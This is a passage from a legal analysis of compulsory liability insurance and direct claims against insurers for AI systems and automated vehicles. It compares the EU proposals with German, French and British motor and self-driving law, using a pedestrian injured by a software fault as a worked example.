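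Many backend operators might not have had to insure under the regulation. Article 3 includes a backend operator only if the Product Liability Directive does not already cover its liability, and in paragraph 8 of the same resolution Parliament asks the Commission to widen that directive's definition of "producer" to include backend operators. If the Commission had followed both requests, it would have removed much of the reason for a separate backend insurance duty. The pedestrian could still have sued the software company under product liability law, but she would have had to prove a defect, and the company would not have had to insure.

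Recital 22 suggests investigating whether insurance could attach to the product instead of the responsible person, but the draft does not develop this idea. A single policy for each robot, with a number on its casing, would have let a victim find the insurer without first working out who controlled what.

### Before and after the 2020 proposal

The comparison with cars goes back at least to the Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. In it, the Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain robots, backed by a fund for uninsured damage. It also proposed a register in which people could look up the fund linked to a robot. This would have given victims more information than the 2020 draft, but the Parliament did not propose a direct claim.

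In November 2019, a Commission expert group on liability for new technologies was more cautious about compulsory insurance. It considered such cover more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less likely the operator could compensate victims itself. Its recommendation did not include a direct claim. The group also distinguished between frontend and backend operators, but wanted strict liability to fall on the one with more control over the risk. The Parliament instead proposed making both liable, which would spare the victim from finding out who had more control but require two companies to insure the same accident.

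The Commission's September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive included neither compulsory insurance nor a direct claim. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, and it left strict liability and the need for insurance to a later review. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 16 July 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, so that review will not take place.

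The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a victim can sue the developer of defective software without proving fault. It does not require manufacturers to insure and gives victims no direct claim against an insurer. If the liable companies are insolvent, Member States may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones.

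A 2025 study for the Parliament's legal committee by Andrea Bertolini, a private law professor, returned to strict liability for high-risk systems. Its central recommendation is to hold a single operator responsible. This recommendation does not include a duty to insure or a direct claim, but it would make the insurer easier to find because the victim would not have to choose between several operators.

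American proposals from 2026 also concentrate on liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, one of which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It mentions no insurance duty in any of them. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has drafted a separate bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

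The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly, jointly and severally liable. The bill would not help the pedestrian, because it applies only to catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. The summary also lists no duty to insure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, however, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

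### Can insurers cover these risks?

The main practical objection to the 2020 proposal is that insurers might refuse to sell the policies it required, or charge too much for them. In paragraph 25, the Parliament acknowledged that insurers lacked data on AI risks and found it difficult to develop suitable products. It rejected a publicly funded EU compensation mechanism as a way to fill the gaps, but also warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market could lead to disproportionately high premiums. It wanted the Commission to address this by working with insurers on data and new models. Under recital 22, Member States could also set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as a mass accident whose losses far exceed the caps.

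Developments in the United States since then seem to support the objection. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. A standard exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies has been available since 1 January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim's allegation alone could remove the cover. But an insurer that files for an exclusion does not necessarily use it. AIG obtained the option and said it had no current plans to apply it.

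A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of corporate insurance. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. The exclusions are less of a problem for the pedestrian than they appear, because many of them pair a risk with a policy that was never meant for it. Bodily injury and damage to tangible property caused by AI defects, the main kinds of harm that the Parliament's draft covers, remain insurable under general and product liability policies.

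Specialist insurers have also begun to sell AI policies. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Both limits are well above the draft's €2 million cap for bodily harm, but not all of these policies cover physical accidents. Armilla's covers risks such as underperformance and inaccurate output, so a high limit does not show that a robot operator could use such a policy to satisfy the draft's duty to insure.

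Correlated losses are a harder problem. Insurers can normally spread risk because accidents happen independently, but a faulty update may cause every robot in a fleet to make the same mistake. Suppose it leads to 1,000 accidents, each causing €50,000 of bodily harm. The draft does not settle whether each accident is a separate operation under Article 5 or the whole fleet counts as one system in one operation. If the accidents are separate operations, every victim receives full compensation, and the software company's insurer could face claims of €50 million from a single error. If they are all part of one operation, the victims share €2 million and receive €2,000 each.

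The case for compulsory cover is still good. If insurance is voluntary, the operators with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy it, which pushes up the price for everyone else. A duty to insure brings safer operators into the pool too. It also produces the claims data insurers need to set premiums, and protects people harmed by the operators least able to pay. Waiting for that data before requiring cover could take a long time, since the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature.

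It is less certain that insurers would make operators safer. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce security. A duty to insure could make this worse, because operators that want only a certificate would look for the cheapest policy. Paragraph 25 anticipates this danger, but the draft sets no standards for policies beyond the amounts and extent of compensation.

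The objection therefore justifies limiting accumulated losses and defining the minimum cover carefully, but not abandoning compulsory insurance for physical accidents. The Parliament's draft would also have needed to provide for operators that no insurer accepts. German motor insurers must accept most applicants, but the draft places no such duty on anyone. An operator that could not buy a policy, and had no existing cover or corporate fund that met the requirements, could not lawfully have run its robots.

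## How do automated-vehicle laws use claims against insurers?

Automated-vehicle laws use these claims in two ways. In Germany and France, the insurer pays because someone else, usually the car's keeper, is liable to the victim. In Great Britain, a 2018 statute makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, whether or not anyone else is liable.

The difference between the German and British approaches comes mainly from older liability law. German keepers were strictly liable for accidents long before automated vehicles, so replacing the driver with software changes little for the victim. British victims generally have to prove that a driver was careless, and traditional motor insurance covers the driver's fault. But accidents with automated vehicles are more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *The road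 ahead*.

### Germany: the keeper remains liable

Under § 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), the keeper is strictly liable if the operation of a vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and controls its use, usually the owner. Force majeure is a defence, but a software fault does not qualify because it originates in the vehicle. The driver is also liable under § 18, unless they prove they were not at fault.

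The Bundestag has amended the Act twice for automation. Since 2017, drivers have been allowed to hand control to an automated system and take their attention off the road. They must be ready to take over when the system alerts them to do so, or when they should notice that conditions are no longer suitable for it. Whoever activates the system still counts as the driver. If it fails without warning, the driver can probably disprove fault, but the victim can still claim against the keeper.

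The 2021 reform, which began as the government bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), allows vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2026 research paper of the Bundestag describes this supervisor as a new party who can be held liable. The presumption of fault in § 18 applies only to drivers, so a victim who sues the supervisor has to prove carelessness. Strict liability normally does not apply to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, but the reform applies it to autonomous ones while they are driving themselves.

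Section 12 caps strict liability at €5 million per accident for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. The 2017 reform doubled both caps for accidents caused by automated driving, and the 2021 reform extended the higher caps to autonomous vehicles. The legal minimum for personal injury insurance is only €7.5 million, so a keeper can owe more than the policy must cover. Many German motor policies provide far more than the minimum. The caps do not apply if the victim proves fault.

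The keeper must insure the vehicle under the Compulsory Insurance Act, and § 115(1) number 1 of the Insurance Contract Act gives the victim a direct claim against the insurer under any policy that satisfies that duty. The legislature therefore needed no new rule on insurers and only had to add the supervisor to the people whose liability the policy covers. The text that the legal committee of the Deutscher Bundestag approved in December 2023 lists the supervisor alongside the keeper, owner and driver. Including the supervisor matters most in a very serious accident, because a careless supervisor's liability is uncapped and the victim can claim for it against the same insurer.

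German law gives less protection to the person in the driver's seat. Section 8 excludes strict liability towards anyone who was helping to operate the vehicle. A driver injured while the software was in control therefore usually has no claim against the keeper's insurer, and has to sue the manufacturer or rely on separate accident cover.

### France: the 1985 Act still applies

Under the French traffic accident Act of 5 July 1985, known as the *loi Badinter*, the driver or keeper of a motor vehicle involved in an accident must compensate the victim and cannot plead force majeure or the act of a third party. An injured pedestrian loses the claim for bodily harm only if her own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people lose the claim only if they deliberately sought the harm.

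Because the keeper has to insure the car, the victim can claim directly against the insurer under Article L124-3 of the Insurance Code. The insurer must also make her an offer within set time limits, even if she has not sued.

A French order of 14 April 2021 introduced rules for vehicles with delegated driving, mainly on criminal liability. The driver is not criminally responsible for offences that result from the system's driving while it is in control under its conditions of use. The manufacturer can be criminally liable for unintentionally causing death or injury during that time if it was at fault. The order did not change the 1985 Act or the duty to insure. A companion order of the same date gives insurers access to data on whether the system was driving, to the extent they need it to determine compensation.

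The keeper of a driverless car may be harder to identify, because the French courts look for the person with use, direction and control of it, and a company that updates the software remotely has some of that control. But the courts presume that the owner is the keeper, so a pedestrian would normally claim against the owner's insurer first, leaving the insurer and the software company to argue about control afterwards.

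### Great Britain: the insurer itself is liable

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 introduced a system in which the victim claims from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the vehicle or software manufacturer. The law firm Clyde & Co calls this the "single insurer" approach in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018).

Section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since 21 April 2021, makes the insurer liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place and someone suffers damage as a result. Under section 8, the vehicle need only have partly caused the accident. The Act does not require fault or a defect, but it leaves the meaning of "caused" to the courts, so an insurer could still argue that a pedestrian who ran into the road was the sole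 cause.

The insured person can claim too, so someone injured in the driver's seat is better off than in Germany. The Act covers death, personal injury and property damage, but not damage to the car itself or to property in the insured person's custody. Liability for property damage is limited to the compulsory insurance amount, currently £1.2 million per accident, while liability for personal injury has no limit.

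Section 3 reduces the compensation if the victim was partly responsible, as in an ordinary negligence claim. The person in charge of the vehicle receives nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when that was inappropriate.

Under section 4, a policy may exclude or limit the insurer's liability to an insured person if the accident directly results from prohibited software alterations that this person made or knew about. It may do the same if the accident directly results from this person's failure to install updates that they knew, or should have known, were safety-critical, meaning that the vehicle would be unsafe to use without them. The insurer cannot use either exclusion against a pedestrian. It must pay her in full and may then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. In German motor insurance,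 by contrast, a breach that releases the insurer can reduce what it owes the victim to the minimum sum.

Under section 5, anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident, such as the manufacturer, is liable to the insurer in the same way. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has settled the amount the insurer owes, it has two years to bring this claim. If it recovers more than it paid, it must pass the difference to the victim. For example, if a pedestrian settles for £100,000 and the insurer later recovers £120,000 from the manufacturer, the insurer must pay her the extra £20,000.

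The Act works less well for uninsured cars, because there is no insurer to hold liable. It makes the owner liable instead only if the vehicle is in the public service of the Crown or belongs to a public body exempt from the duty to insure. The law firm HSF Kramer states this rule too broadly in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), where it says that the owner of an uninsured automated vehicle is liable. Someone hit by an uninsured private car would have to find a person who was at fault. In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, recommended that the government arrange compensation for these victims. In Germany, the keeper would be strictly liable even without insurance, and the guarantee fund would pay.

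### What is in force in late 2026?

The 2018 Act currently applies only to vehicles that the Secretary of State has listed as capable of safely driving themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace this list with a system of authorisation, but keep the insurer's liability. It will also make it easier to establish whether a car was driving itself. The current test is whether the car was in a mode in which nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. Under the 2024 Act, the test will be whether an authorised automation feature was engaged, and the authorisation will specify when a feature counts as engaged.

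Those amendments have not yet replaced the 2018 rules. The official guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for full implementation and says the list will govern pilot services until then. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that most of Part 5 of the 2024 Act, which covers permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026. Much of the rest still needs secondary legislation.

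The 2024 Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The government can issue a redress notice if this entity breaches its regulatory duties and road users suffer loss, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by the law firm CMS. Civil claims by other road users will still go to the insurer.

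London's first commercial robotaxi service, which Uber and the British developer Wayve launched on 3 September 2026, does not test these rules. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that every car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible. The victim of an accident would therefore have to show that the driver was negligent, as in an ordinary driving case.

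### The same software fault in Germany and Great Britain

Suppose a privately owned car is driving itself through a town. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the software wrongly classifies her as a stationary object and does not brake. Her losses are €100,000, or £100,000 in the British version of the example. The owner has paid the premium and installed every update, and the British car is on the government's list.

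| | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What the pedestrian must prove against the insurer | the operation of the insured car injured her, and the amount of her loss | a listed and insured car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, and the amount of her loss |
| What she need not prove | fault, a defect, or whether the software was driving | fault or a defect |
| What the insurer can plead | force majeure, or her own carelessness | another sole cause, or her own carelessness |
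| What the insurer must prove against the manufacturer under product liability law | a defect that caused the injury | a defect that caused the injury |
| Ceiling on personal injury claims | €10 million, unless someone was at fault | none |

In Germany, the pedestrian uses the car's registration number to identify the insurer and sends it her claim. Under the Bundestag committee's text, the insurer has three months to make a reasoned offer or explain why it disputes the claim. If liability is clear and she has quantified her loss, the insurer owes interest if its offer is late. It pays her €100,000 and cannot recover this from the keeper, because the keeper has complied with the policy.

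The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. The keeper and the manufacturer are both liable to the pedestrian, so the keeper has a right to contribution, which passes to the insurer when it pays (§ 86 of the Insurance Contract Act). Because the keeper did nothing wrong, a court could make the manufacturer bear the whole loss. But the insurer must first prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it put the car on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the insurer relies on general tort law instead, it must still prove the defect, but the courts then presume that the manufacturer was at fault.

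In Great Britain, the pedestrian must also show that the car was driving itself. If she cannot, she can bring an ordinary negligence claim against the person in the driver's seat. The same insurer would probably pay either way, but it has a reason to dispute who was driving if she would struggle to prove negligence. Once the insurer has paid her £100,000, section 5 lets it claim against the manufacturer. The insurer must still show that the manufacturer is liable, usually in negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act requires proof of a defect and allows a similar defence based on the state of knowledge.

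If a court found the pedestrian 25 per cent responsible for stepping out without looking, she would receive 75,000 in either country. In France she would receive the full €100,000, because ordinary carelessness does not reduce a pedestrian's claim for bodily harm.

### Does recourse against manufacturers work?

There is little practical experience with these laws. Insurers have probably never used section 5 of the British Act, although it has been in force for more than five years. In September 2026 Popa found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process for a driverless permit. A managing director quoted by Insurance Times (2025) said no one could fully judge how this insurance would work in practice until detailed legislation existed.

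The main obstacle is evidence. The law firm DWF argues in *Clearing the road ahead* that insurers need time-stamped data showing whether the car was in autonomous mode. German law requires automated cars to record some of this data. Under section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, they must record the time and their position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The car's keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need it for a claim.

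But such records only show who was driving; they don't explain why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. To prove a defect, the insurer may need sensor recordings, the software version and the manufacturer's test results, most of which the manufacturer holds. A Florida lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, shows how important such evidence can be. Tesla said it could not find important data from the car, but an expert for the victims recovered it. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the fatal crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

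Such an investigation is worth its cost after a death, but seldom after a minor injury. If an expert report on the software costs €200,000, no insurer would buy it to recover €10,000 for a broken wrist. If the same fault causes 500 such accidents, the insurers together have €5 million to recover, far more than the report costs. But they would have to notice the pattern and share the cost, which is difficult if each sees only a few of the accidents.

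The EU's new Product Liability Directive should help, because it lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume a defect. Insurers and others who take over a victim's claim can use it too. But it covers only newer products, so most disputes over cars already on the road will follow the old rules.

Insurers and manufacturers could also agree in advance how to share losses. German liability insurers already agree with social insurers to pay a fixed share of each claim without arguing about who was at fault. With a similar agreement, an insurer and a carmaker would not need expert reports. The problem may be smaller for robotaxis, because one company can develop the software, own the fleet and buy the insurance. Its insurer would then be seeking recourse against its own customer, and the two can deal with software faults in the policy and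 the premium.

For now, recourse against manufacturers looks realistic for serious injuries and for faults that affect many cars, but much less so for ordinary accidents. This doesn't affect the pedestrian, because the insurer has already paid her. But if insurers rarely recover what they paid, car owners pay for software defects through their premiums, and manufacturers have less reason to prevent those defects.

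### What supports the claim in motor law

A right to sue the insurer is of little use to a victim who cannot identify the insurer. For cars, national information centres can look up the insurer from the registration plate. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021), which amended the motor insurance directive, requires insurers to supply this information and to tell the centre when a policy no longer covers a registered vehicle.

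If the vehicle is uninsured or unidentified, the victim can apply directly to the guarantee fund under Article 10 of the motor insurance directive. The fund must give her a reasoned reply. Member States may not make her prove first that the person liable is unable or unwilling to pay. They may exclude compensation for property damage caused by unidentified vehicles, but not if the fund has compensated someone for significant personal injuries from the same accident. In that case, they may require the victim to bear up to €500 of the property damage.

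Since the 2021 amendments, every Member State must have a body that compensates its residents if a motor insurer enters bankruptcy or winding-up proceedings. This body has three months to make an offer or give a reasoned reply, and another three months to pay after the victim accepts. It can then reclaim the money from its counterpart in the insurer's home country. In Germany, this body is Verkehrsopferhilfe, the association that also runs the guarantee fund.

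The European Union directive also sets minimum cover for personal injury and, for property damage, at least €1.3 million per accident. The Commission must review these amounts against consumer prices every five years, and the first period ends on 22 December 2026. France and the United Kingdom require unlimited cover for personal injury, which protects victims better if a software fault sends a car into a crowd.

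Insurers can offer such high cover at affordable prices partly because they have long loss records. Policyholders can obtain a statement of their past claims, and the 2021 directive provides for a standard format across the EU. Insurers can learn a good deal from these records about how a person drives, but very little about a new version of a car's software. One update can also change the risk of every car that receives it, which makes even recent figures less reliable.

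The first data on driverless cars are encouraging but limited. In December 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in the United States with those for human drivers. They found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims, but Waymo's figures rested on only nine property claims and two injury claims. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that American safety results will carry over to London's complex streets, and an insurer setting premiums there would have the same doubt.

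The EU has not yet written separate motor insurance rules for automated vehicles. Article 28c, which the 2021 directive added, requires the Commission to report by 24 December 2030 on how the rules work with new technology, "in particular with regard to autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles". The Commission must also consider whether the directive covers the right vehicles, given the accident risks of each kind, and can attach a legislative proposal to the report.

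Article 28(1) now expressly allows Member States to require motor insurance for land machines outside the directive's definition of a vehicle. Germany already goes further than the directive by generally requiring insurance for vehicles that can exceed 6 kilometres per hour, whatever their weight. A delivery robot that cannot exceed walking pace still falls outside the German requirement.
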